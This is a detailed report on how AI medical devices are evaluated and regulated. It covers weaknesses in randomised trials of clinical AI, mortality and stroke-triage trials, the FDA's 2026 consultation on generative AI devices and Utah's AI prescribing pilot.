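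Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about changes in where and how hospitals use their products, and check whether similar patients get similar results. In autumn 2025 the agency asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

### The case for proportionate evidence

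The FDA says every device on the list has passed a review of its safety and effectiveness, which includes checking whether the study suited the intended use. Some manufacturers consider this review excessive. Harrison.ai's petition called the American process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's argument that manufacturers often offer American hospitals a reduced version of their products, cleared for a few narrow tasks.

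RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would let entirely new products into clinics without review, and noted that prospective trials of medical AI were still relatively scarce. The FDA refused the petition, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The agency added in its letter, which Carey quotes, that a company with one clearance may not be proficient in the methods its next device would need.

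There is still a good argument against requiring outcome trials for every device on the list. Many of the devices measure something or put scans in order, a clinician checks the result, and a trial could outlast the software version it tests. How many devices this argument covers depends on how they are classified. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classifies the same 1,357 entries by what the AI does.

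| Function | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images and signals | 780 | 57.5% |
| Decision support and prediction | 380 | 28.0% |
| Treatment planning and support | 104 | 7.7% |
| Measurement and modelling | 78 | 5.7% |
| Workflow and information management | 15 | 1.1% |

On this count, tools that only measure or manage information make up 7% of the list. The share appears much larger under the FDA's product codes. In Alshahrani's data, 399 entries are imaging machines, 466 are general image-processing software and 86 are triage software, together 59% of the list. Much of the difference probably comes from software that outlines or enhances part of an image, which could be classed as either measurement or interpretation, depending on who is classifying it.

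The argument is most convincing for imaging machines. When AI removes noise from a CT scan, a radiologist still reads the scan, so a comparison of image quality provides most of the evidence needed. A trial that followed thousands of patients to see whether less noisy scans extended their lives would make little sense.

It is fairly convincing for triage software too. According to *AI in imaging*, these products' labels state that they are not for primary diagnosis and that clinicians must still review the full images. If the software fails to flag a brain bleed, the radiologist should still find it, though perhaps later, because flagged scans have moved ahead in the queue. The remaining danger is that radiologists look less carefully at unflagged scans, as they seem to have done with the early mammography software.

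Measurement is not always low-risk. Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes software that underestimated the expected dose in one area of a patient's treatment, and a doctor cannot easily check a number like that by eye.

The argument does not apply to autonomous software, because no clinician checks its results. It also does not apply to software that changes who gets treated, such as the mammography readers, polyp detectors, blood-pressure index and sepsis alerts. The FDA has authorised both kinds of product through the same routes as software that cleans up images, and often on the same kind of evidence.

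Cost is a more serious objection for these devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: a retrospective test on diverse data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and outcome trials of at least 2,000 people afterwards. A single minimum size does not suit such different products. In HYT, about 7% of the patients who had standard care developed serious kidney injury. A trial of 2,000 such patients would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 4%, a larger reduction than most monitors are likely to achieve. Detecting a fall to 6% would take about 19,000 patients. The Swedish mammography trial included more than 100,000 women and was still too small to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers.

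A health system that already plans to buy the software can run a large trial for much less money by installing it at randomly chosen sites first, as the Veterans Health Administration did with GI Genius. The same design would suit sepsis alerts, because patients die or recover within weeks and hospitals already record these outcomes. A trial of polyp detection would take much longer, because most of the cancers the software might prevent would not appear for years.

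## Faults that recur in randomised trials of clinical AI

Randomised trials are the best way to learn whether software changes what happens to patients, but many published ones have weaknesses that can make the software look better than it is. Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86 trials published between 2018 and late 2023 in which AI influenced real care (*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 2024). In 70 of them (81%), the main result favoured the AI.

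Most of the trials (54, or 63%) took place at a single centre, and the median trial analysed 359 patients. The main endpoint in 46 trials was a measure of diagnosis, such as a detection rate. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 trials, and four groups, three of them companies, ran 24 of those.

A success rate of 81% is suspiciously high, because even if every product worked and every trial had the usual 80% chance of finding the effect, only about 80% would succeed. Trials with a few hundred patients rarely have an 80% chance of finding an effect unless it is large. Some software does have large effects on detection, but Han and colleagues also think some unsuccessful trials were probably never published.

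Journals have long used the CONSORT checklist for reports of randomised trials. In 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* added 14 items for AI, such as the version of the algorithm and the handling of poor-quality data. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 later trials against the full list, known as CONSORT-AI, in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*. The median trial met 90% of the items, although only 10 trials mentioned using CONSORT-AI.

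That figure measures how fully investigators described their trials, not how good the trials were. An investigator can meet the item on blinding by stating that nobody was blinded. Many trials also missed important items, and only 31% met the one on access to the full protocol.

### What the 2026 reviews found

Four reviews published between August and October 2026 graded trials by their risk of bias, or how far the design or conduct could have distorted the result. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covered cardiology, and Taj and colleagues covered internal medicine. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) and *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) covered primary care. These two also included non-randomised studies,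 which contribute to their findings on how care was delivered.

| | Randomised trials | Low / some / high risk of bias | Delivery of care | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 31 | 7 / 15 / 9 | Mostly better | Better in the three trials with a clinical event as main endpoint |
| Taj and colleagues | 6 | 3 / 2 / 1 | Better in five trials | Fewer deaths in one trial |
| Jain and colleagues | 6 | 0 / 6 / 0 | Mixed | No benefit in the two trials that measured them |
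| Naye and colleagues | 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 | Better for screening, referral and alerts | Limited and inconsistent |

Risk-of-bias grades depend a good deal on who assigns them. All four teams assessed the same American trial of AI-read electrocardiograms in primary care. Two rated it "some concerns" and the other two rated it at high risk of bias, so the reasons given for a grade are more useful than the grade itself.

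### Clinicians who know which patients have the software

A placebo can keep both doctor and patient from knowing who receives a drug, but a doctor always knows whether an AI alert has appeared. Only two of the 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed were double-blind, and 18 gave no details of blinding. Doctors who know they are testing a product may search harder or order more tests, as endoscopists may have done in the polyp trials.

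The primary care trial that divided the reviewers shows a less obvious way this can happen. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Yao and colleagues tested software that reads an ordinary ECG for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps too little of its blood with each beat. They randomised 120 care teams to receive the software's results or not. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group.

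The trial included only patients who had an ECG, and the doctors deciding whom to test already knew which group they were in. Taj and colleagues criticise this because doctors in the AI group might have ordered ECGs for different kinds of patients. The data are fairly reassuring, since the software flagged 6.0% of patients in both groups, and it should have flagged more in the AI group if those doctors had been testing sicker people.

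### A comparison group that receives too little

Software can look effective because the other group had no comparable test, as in the ACCESS trial of IDx-DR.

A trial by Boustani and colleagues, reviewed by Jain and colleagues, shows how much the comparison matters. It tested a model that searches health records for signs of dementia. One group of clinics used the model alone, another combined it with a questionnaire for patients, and the rest gave usual care. Doctors newly diagnosed dementia in 10.3% of patients with the model alone, 15.4% with the model and questionnaire, and 12.4% with usual care. Only the combination led to significantly more diagnoses than usual care.

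If the investigators had tested only the combination, the result would have looked like a success for AI. Even with three groups, they could not tell whether the model contributed anything, because no clinics used the questionnaire alone. Naye and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding studies in which clinics received something else along with the software.

The sepsis trials show a similar pattern. In Ohio, patients got antibiotics about 42 minutes sooner than under standard care, but in Thailand they got them only four minutes sooner than with a simpler alert. The hospitals also differed in other ways.

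### Endpoints that the software brings about by itself

An endpoint can be so close to what the software does that success is almost guaranteed. ACCESS counted the AI test itself as a completed eye examination. In other trials, the software alerts doctors that a patient probably has a disease, and the endpoint is how many patients receive that diagnosis.

In a Taiwanese trial of 520 patients, software looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and alerted the doctor. Ong and colleagues report that the alert led to new diagnoses at 1.40 times the rate without it, and to prescriptions of blood-thinning drugs at 1.85 times the rate (both figures are hazard ratios). Other trials have shown that these drugs prevent strokes, so the extra prescriptions were probably worthwhile. But strokes and deaths did not differ significantly between the groups, and the trial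 was too small to settle whether the alert reduces them.

Ong and colleagues warn that extra tests and diagnoses can add cost and burden without improving health. Investigators can guard against this by also counting an outcome that the software cannot produce directly, as MASAI did with interval cancers.

### Patients of the same clinician in both groups

If the same doctor treats patients in both groups, habits learned from the software can carry over to patients in the control group. This contamination usually makes the software look less effective, but it can make it look more effective if doctors become less attentive without the software, as the Polish colonoscopy researchers suspect.

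Contamination was possible in the Thai sepsis trial. The investigators randomised work shifts in one emergency department, and each kind of shift had its own alert on a shared screen. Staff who worked both kinds could have carried what they learned from one to the other. Taj and colleagues also note that the groups were unequal, with 256 patients on AI shifts and 318 on the others, and that staff knew which alert they had. Contamination may have reduced the four-minute gain, and enthusiasm for the new alert may have increased it.

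Trials usually limit contamination by randomising whole clinics or care teams, known as clusters. But investigators may then recruit patients after the doctors know their own group, as in the American ECG trial.

### Small trials at one hospital

Small trials can exaggerate benefits even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose software raises detection from 30% to 35%, and a trial tests it on 359 patients, the median trial size that Han and colleagues found, split equally between two groups. The trial has only about a one in six chance of finding a significant gain. To reach significance, the measured gain must be nearly 10 percentage points, about twice the true gain. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated gains.

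An extreme example is a 2017 American trial, with 27 patients at one centre, of software that monitored whether stroke patients took their medicine. Ong and colleagues list it as a success, with a 50% improvement in adherence, but note that the investigators did not test whether the share of adherent patients differed between the groups.

Running a trial at a single hospital adds another problem, because the staff may be unusually keen on the software or may have helped to develop it. Enrolling more patients there would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for this.

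### Software that changes during or after the trial

A drug's formula stays the same, but a company can update AI software every few months. If the company updates it during a trial, the result is an average over two versions, and if it does so later, doctors have evidence about a version they no longer use. Only 20% of the trials that Martindale and colleagues checked stated the algorithm's version, so readers often cannot tell whether it changed.

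The Ohio sepsis trial tested Epic's original model, set to alert at a predicted probability of 5%. Epic released a rebuilt model the year the trial was published, and none of the trials that Taj and colleagues included tested the rebuilt model.

General-purpose language models change even faster. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Their median diagnostic reasoning scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this result is a poor guide to what physicians could gain from AI today.

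### Results that stay unpublished or change before publication

Martindale and colleagues excluded from their search 104 registry entries for trials that were still running or unpublished. That number does not show how many of the trials failed. Investigators can also report a trial selectively, by changing the main endpoint once they have data or by emphasising a secondary result. Eight of the 16 unsuccessful trials that Han and colleagues reviewed reported a significant improvement in a secondary endpoint.

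Taj and colleagues found such a discrepancy in a trial by Tsai and colleagues, which tested an alert for low ejection fraction in 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan. Tsai's team updated the trial's registration after they finished collecting data, changing both the definition of the main outcome and the follow-up period. They reported new diagnoses in 1.5% of patients with the alert and 1.1% without.

Those percentages correspond to about 103 and 75 patients, so a different cut-off or time limit could have changed the result noticeably. The investigators may have had other reasons for changing the definition, but registration exists to rule out choosing one because it gives a better result. They also assigned patients to groups by record number, so staff could have predicted who would get the alert. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*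 reports that deaths and the use of heart ultrasound hardly differed between the groups.

### The electrocardiogram trial that counted deaths

A larger Taiwanese trial avoided several of these faults. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 hospital patients in the care of 39 physicians. The software used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death. In one group, it warned the physician when the patient's score was higher than that of 95% of people in the earlier research on which the scale was based. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* reports that the software also scored the other group, but physicians did not see those results until the trial ended. The investigators could therefore compare the patients flagged in each group.

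| Within 90 days | Alert | No alert | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Deaths, flagged patients | 16% | 23% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Deaths from heart disease, flagged patients | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

Death was a good endpoint because an alert cannot improve the result just by being there, and a doctor's enthusiasm cannot change how a death is recorded. Topol, a cardiologist and co-author of the review by Han and colleagues, wrote in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that no earlier published trial of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main aim.

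The benefit was concentrated in flagged patients. This is better seen as support for the result, though Taj and colleagues treat it as a reason for caution. An alert can help only the patients it flags, and the investigators had planned the analysis of flagged patients in advance. If the groups with and without the alert were equal in size, there were about 55 fewer deaths with the alert, roughly 45 of them among flagged patients.

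The 93% reduction in deaths from heart disease is much less certain, because it is based on one or two deaths with the alert and about 16 without. The true reduction could be far smaller. The percentages apply only to flagged patients, but *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* presents them as if they applied to the whole groups. Most of the deaths avoided were from causes other than heart disease.

Lin, Liu and colleagues found that flagged patients received more intensive care with the alert, but they could not fully explain how it reduced deaths. In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Lin said that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, since doctors would have given intensive care to the clearly ill anyway.

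Insight's *Theory to Therapy* objects that physicians knew which patients were in the alert group and may have given them better care whether or not their risk was high. Prompting better care is partly how the alert is meant to work. The software identified patients at high risk, since almost a quarter of those it flagged in the comparison group died. But the trial cannot show whether AI was needed, because physicians in the comparison group received no warning, and a simpler score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure might have prompted the same response.

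Each physician had patients in both groups. The trial would have underestimated the benefit if alerts made physicians more watchful in general, and overestimated it if flagged patients took intensive care beds that others needed. The overall result was barely statistically significant, and some of the investigators could profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The trial is still the best evidence so far that an AI alert can save lives, and another hospital system should repeat it.

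### The stroke-triage trial

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can pull the clot out through a thin tube, usually inserted at the groin. This procedure, called thrombectomy, works better the sooner it starts. Software from Viz.ai looks for such a blockage on a scan and alerts the stroke team on their phones within minutes.

In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues tested the software at four stroke centres around Houston. They considered it impractical to randomise individual patients, because staff who were unsure whether an alert would come might lose time. They instead used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the software, in random order. The centres switched it on six weeks apart, but the academic hospital was always last because it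 had more staff to train.

| | Before the software (140 patients) | With the software (103 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
| Independent after 90 days | 32% | 42% |
| Died | 31% | 13% |

After adjustment, thrombectomy started 11.2 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). The gain stayed the same when the investigators allowed for improvement over time, a serious source of bias in simpler studies because hospitals are always trying to speed up stroke care. The software may not explain the whole gain. It came with a group messaging app, and the investigators suggest that teams may have worked faster because colleagues could see their response.

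The difference in independence was not significant (odds ratio 1.3, confidence interval 0.42 to 4.0). That interval is too wide for 243 patients, so the investigators probably had 90-day results for only about 50 of them. Even with complete data, the trial would have been too small. If starting treatment 11 minutes sooner raised the share of independent patients from 35% to 37%, a trial would need about 18,000 patients to detect the increase reliably.

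The fall in deaths is far too large for 11 minutes to explain. The investigators found no clear reason for it and did not adjust the figures for differences between patients. Fewer patients in the later group had blockages in the internal carotid artery, which carry a higher risk of death. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so any change in whom doctors chose to treat could have altered the death rate.

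Studies elsewhere also found faster treatment, but their designs were weaker. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* reports that, among 262 patients, treatment started 15 minutes sooner after a hospital network installed the software. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, also compared patients before and after the software was introduced, and one of the researchers worked for Viz.ai.

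### Why a good result may not carry over to another hospital

The benefit in a trial depends on the care the comparison group received and on what staff could do with the tool's output. A stroke centre that already starts thrombectomy within an hour has less time to save than the Houston centres had. A hospital with no free intensive care beds may gain little from an alert that works by sending patients there. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* similarly says that the effect of diagnosing heart attacks faster depends on crowding, staff experience and whether a treatment room is free.

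Pragmatic trials reduce this problem by testing software with the usual staff and few restrictions on patients. They measure the effect of providing the software, including the effect of people ignoring it. In an English trial, software picked out people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, and their doctors' practices offered them a test. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 5.63% of high-risk people in the software group were diagnosed, compared with 4.93% under routine care, a difference that was not statistically significant.

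Among those who took the test, the figure was 9.41%, but people who accept a test may differ from those who don't, so comparing them with the whole routine-care group undoes the randomisation. A health service deciding whether to buy the software should use the 5.63% figure.

In a Nigerian trial of 1,195 women during or after pregnancy, doctors using an AI stethoscope were about twice as likely to find a weak heart. A British trial covering about 1.55 million patients randomised general practices to training and support in using AI stethoscopes. New diagnoses of heart failure were 6% lower in the practices given the devices, a difference that could be due to chance. The patients were very different, so the British result does not contradict the Nigerian one, but it shows that giving practices a device that can find disease may not lead to more diagnoses.

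Cluster trials suit this kind of question, but they need many more patients. People treated by the same team tend to resemble one another, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of patients in a cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. The American ECG trial had about 189 patients per team. If *ρ* were only 0.01, the design effect would be 2.9, and its 22,641 patients would provide as much information as about 7,900 randomised individually.

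Randomising only a few clusters, such as the four hospitals in Houston, also leaves a lot to chance, because one unusual hospital can tilt the result. Large cluster trials can measure patient outcomes, however. Ong and colleagues include a Chinese trial of decision-support software for 21,603 stroke patients, in which 26% fewer patients had another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease within three months than in the control group (95% confidence interval 7% to 42%). A reduction that large is surprising for software that only advises doctors, and it needs confirming in hospitals where stroke care is organised differently.

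## The FDA's 2026 consultation on generative AI devices

Generative AI can respond to almost any request, whereas the products in the earlier sections have narrow outputs, such as a referral, a risk score or a green box around a polyp. The FDA defines generative AI as models that emulate their input data to produce new content such as text, images or audio (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions about how to assess medical devices that use it.

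The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. Formal policy may be years away, judging by the precedent described in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, but the main guidance followed years later, and in the meantime the agency made policy through decisions on individual products.

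### Why open-ended text is hard to test

IDx-DR returned one of two results for each patient, so its errors were easy to count. A chatbot's reply might name the right illness, give the wrong dose and omit the advice to go to hospital, so someone has to judge each part. If a reply contains five points and the software gets each one right 98% of the time, about 90% of replies and about 36% of ten-reply conversations contain no error. Most of the errors might be trivial, but a single accuracy figure would not show that.

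The software may also answer the same question differently each time. If it gives a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts, testers would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Users also do not keep to a fixed list of uses. A patient can ask a diabetes assistant about chest pain, and a conversation that began with general information can turn into instructions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one way around this, used in UpDoc, a product that the FDA cleared by 510(k) in December 2025. A language model conducts the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. The company can then test the protocol in the usual way, but the product loses much of the flexibility that makes generative AI attractive.

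Finally, the software can change often, as its maker may alter the model, its instructions, the sources it searches or its safeguards. Many device makers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose system that another company owns and can update. The FDA asks whether foundation model developers would voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own product. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency might rely heavily on the companies to report changes.

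### The FDA's two scales of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, rising from giving information to telling the user to do something, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to acting alone. The other measures how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher a function rates, the more evidence its maker would need.

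Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. A score for the risk of future heart problems only informs the user, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs the user. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Telling the patient to "talk to your doctor" would not lower a tool's risk rating. Tools for patients might be rated riskier than tools for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

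Covington notes that the FDA has not said how the ratings relate to the three device classes, or what evidence each rating would require. A bigger omission is the benefit of a correct output, since both scales measure only the harm a wrong one can do. The early mammography software, for example, would probably have received a modest rating because a radiologist read every image, yet it did not help radiologists find more invasive cancers. The law would still require devices to be effective, but makers often meet that requirement with accuracy data.

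### How a competency assessment would work

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI, similar to the way doctors are assessed. Doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and face reassessment later, but examiners do not test them on every situation that might arise in practice. The FDA would apply this approach to the finished product as users would encounter it, not just to the foundation model.

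The first part is benchmarking, which resembles the examination. Testers would put large numbers of prepared cases to the software and score it on whichever of ten elements suit its purpose:

- **Safety:** whether it escalates an emergency in time, stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and expresses uncertainty when it should.
- **Clinical skill:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses and communicating clearly.
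- **Generalisability:** whether its answers hold up when testers repeat or rephrase a question, and whether it performs as well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy.
- **Agentic conduct:** for software that carries out several steps by itself, whether it notices when a tool has failed and waits for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

Excessive caution, such as sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing reasonable questions, would also count against a product.

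The manufacturer would fix its methods and pass marks in advance and use judges independent of itself and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule to language models used as judges. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, welcomes the use of such judges because expert reviewers are expensive. It suggests that people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and use them to train a model to judge the rest. This would save money, but language models trained on similar text may share misconceptions, so doctors would need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including the cases it passed.

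The pass mark is harder to set. When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Suppose the panel's answers are acceptable in 95% of cases and the median clinician's in 80%. Software that reaches 85% would fail against the panel but pass against the median clinician. Digital Health Insights notes that human clinicians have no strict limit on errors either.

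### Which steps towards a benefit it would test

The second part, clinical confirmation, resembles supervised practice. The FDA lists five methods in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure. A maker would choose among them based on the device's risk, and might not need a prospective study.

| Method | What happens | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software answers stored questions from real patients | Whether the output is right |
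| Shadow deployment | It runs in a working clinic, but its output does not affect care | Whether it copes with live data, and whether the output is right |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult it | Whether it asks the right questions and explains itself |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its handling of real cases | Whether the output is acceptable |
| Prospective study | Investigators test it in new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial | Any step, including patients' health, if there is a comparison group |

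The first four methods mostly test the same things as the accuracy studies of older products. Benchmarking communication goes a little further, because patients are more likely to act on advice they understand. But tests with actors can't show whether real patients can afford the bus fare or a day off work. Most people with retinopathy in the Tanzanian trial's AI group did not see a specialist within eight weeks, and examining the software would not have predicted that.

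The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. A sample of examination questions is a reasonable guide to the rest of a doctor's work because the doctor has also spent years with patients. It may be a poorer guide to software, which can answer difficult questions well and still make mistakes that no doctor would. The questions in public benchmarks may also be in the model's training data, as the FDA acknowledges. Law reports that the agency's 2025 request for comment also described static benchmarks as not designed to predict how a device behaves in real use.

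In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a law firm's blog post, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more basic criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should specify what an open-ended device is supposed to do. Without such a specification, it is unclear how the pass marks would be set.

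### What the comments asked for

Provider groups mainly wanted developers, not doctors, to be accountable for how the products perform, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth lobby, also asked for manufacturer accountability, as well as sandboxes in which federal and state regulators would jointly supervise trials of new products (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The American Hospital Association sent recommendations too (AHA News, 2026, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

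The provider groups have a good case on accuracy, because a doctor cannot test a language model on thousands of cases and may not know that it changed overnight. The company behind IDx-DR has set a precedent by saying it accepts liability for the software's performance. The FDA already leans this way. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. But a developer controls only part of what determines a patient's outcome. Hospitals chose the alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model and decided who received the alerts. If hospitals have no duty to monitor how they use a product, problems with such choices may go unnoticed.

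Business groups objected more to the form of the proposals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales as a guide to managing risk, but opposes using them to decide a device's class or route to market. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and no sudden jumps in requirements that would tempt companies to design devices to avoid crossing a boundary. It also rejects the word "competency", which implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks under stated conditions. Such tests would make results easier to interpret, though they cannot cover everything a user of an open-ended product might ask.

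The Chamber drew on feedback from its members, which include both foundation model developers and device makers. Device makers had taken a similar position before. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, the device makers' lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency already had the powers it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market.

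Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also took part in the 2026 consultation. Their clearest demand, for stronger reporting of problems after sale, dates from the FDA's 2025 request.

Some researchers would go further than the FDA in treating software as an independent practitioner. The FDA's paper cites three journal articles on the subject, including a proposal in *JAMA* to license clinical AI. The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants developers to test their products with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to spot-check them once they are on the market, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He argues that AI could then serve places with few doctors. This approach would at least test the software as it would be used there, since software that works only when a specialist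 corrects it would fail.

### Doubts about the FDA's authority

The FDA left open whether it could adopt these ideas under existing law (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Lenz thinks the ideas for testing devices before sale fit existing processes, but those for controlling them after sale may need new powers.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and expect confusion among regulators. US states, not the FDA, license doctors and decide who may prescribe. If the FDA judged software by something like a medical licensing exam, a state might reasonably ask whether passing it allowed the software to practise there.

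### Proposals for evidence after authorisation

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring after sale. The agency suggests repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking whether performance worsens as patients or data change.

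Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version in one population and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use. The argument is persuasive for errors that appear only in use, but less so for benefit, because all three kinds of monitoring check whether the software still performs as it did at the start. If nobody knew then whether it helped patients, continued good scores would not show whether it does. Lenz adds that FDA policy has long allowed a similar exchange for other devices, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

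The 2025 request for comment also concerned the period after sale. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA asked about performance measures, data sources, how people interact with the software and what should trigger a reassessment. The FDA received more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reports. Medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed universal new requirements. Better reporting would have exposed the faults in Epic's sepsis model sooner, but it would not have shown whether the model's alerts saved lives.

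Abulibdeh and colleagues go beyond monitoring and propose an outcome trial after clearance as the last of their three stages. Theirs is the only one of these proposals that would measure patients' health directly. Its weakness is enforcement, because a company that is already selling its product gains little from a trial that might go badly. The researchers themselves observe that investors reward clearance more than evidence of benefit.

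Different payment rules could change that incentive. Abulibdeh and colleagues blame rules that cover cleared devices whatever the evidence on outcomes. The history of mammography software supports them, because Medicare's payments spread it widely before the largest study found no benefit. Medicare could use coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for a treatment only if patients join an approved study or registry. It has already done this for heart valves inserted through a blood vessel.

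For the first few years, insurers could pay for an AI tool only at clinics that take part in a randomised comparison. This would affect autonomous eye tests, which have their own billing code, but would do little about sepsis alerts, because hospitals generally buy them from their own budgets.

### What Utah's prescribing pilot can and cannot show

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 uses staged monitoring. With the state's approval, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments, without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions retrospectively for patients 101 to 500. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

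The software therefore moves from supervised to autonomous action after 100 patients on the FDA's first scale. This pace is reasonable for acne creams, since a wrong choice seldom does lasting harm. The table shows how likely the checks are to find at least one example of a given error, assuming physicians recognise it whenever they see it. The weekly sample of 20 is hypothetical.

| Error affects | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
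|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | over 99% | 64% |
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

Physicians are likely to catch common mistakes before supervision is relaxed, but they will probably miss rare ones. Weekly sampling is also a slow way to detect a decline in performance. If the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, physicians would need to review about 185 cases, or nine weeks of samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the company replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would be weak evidence of how well the new version performs.

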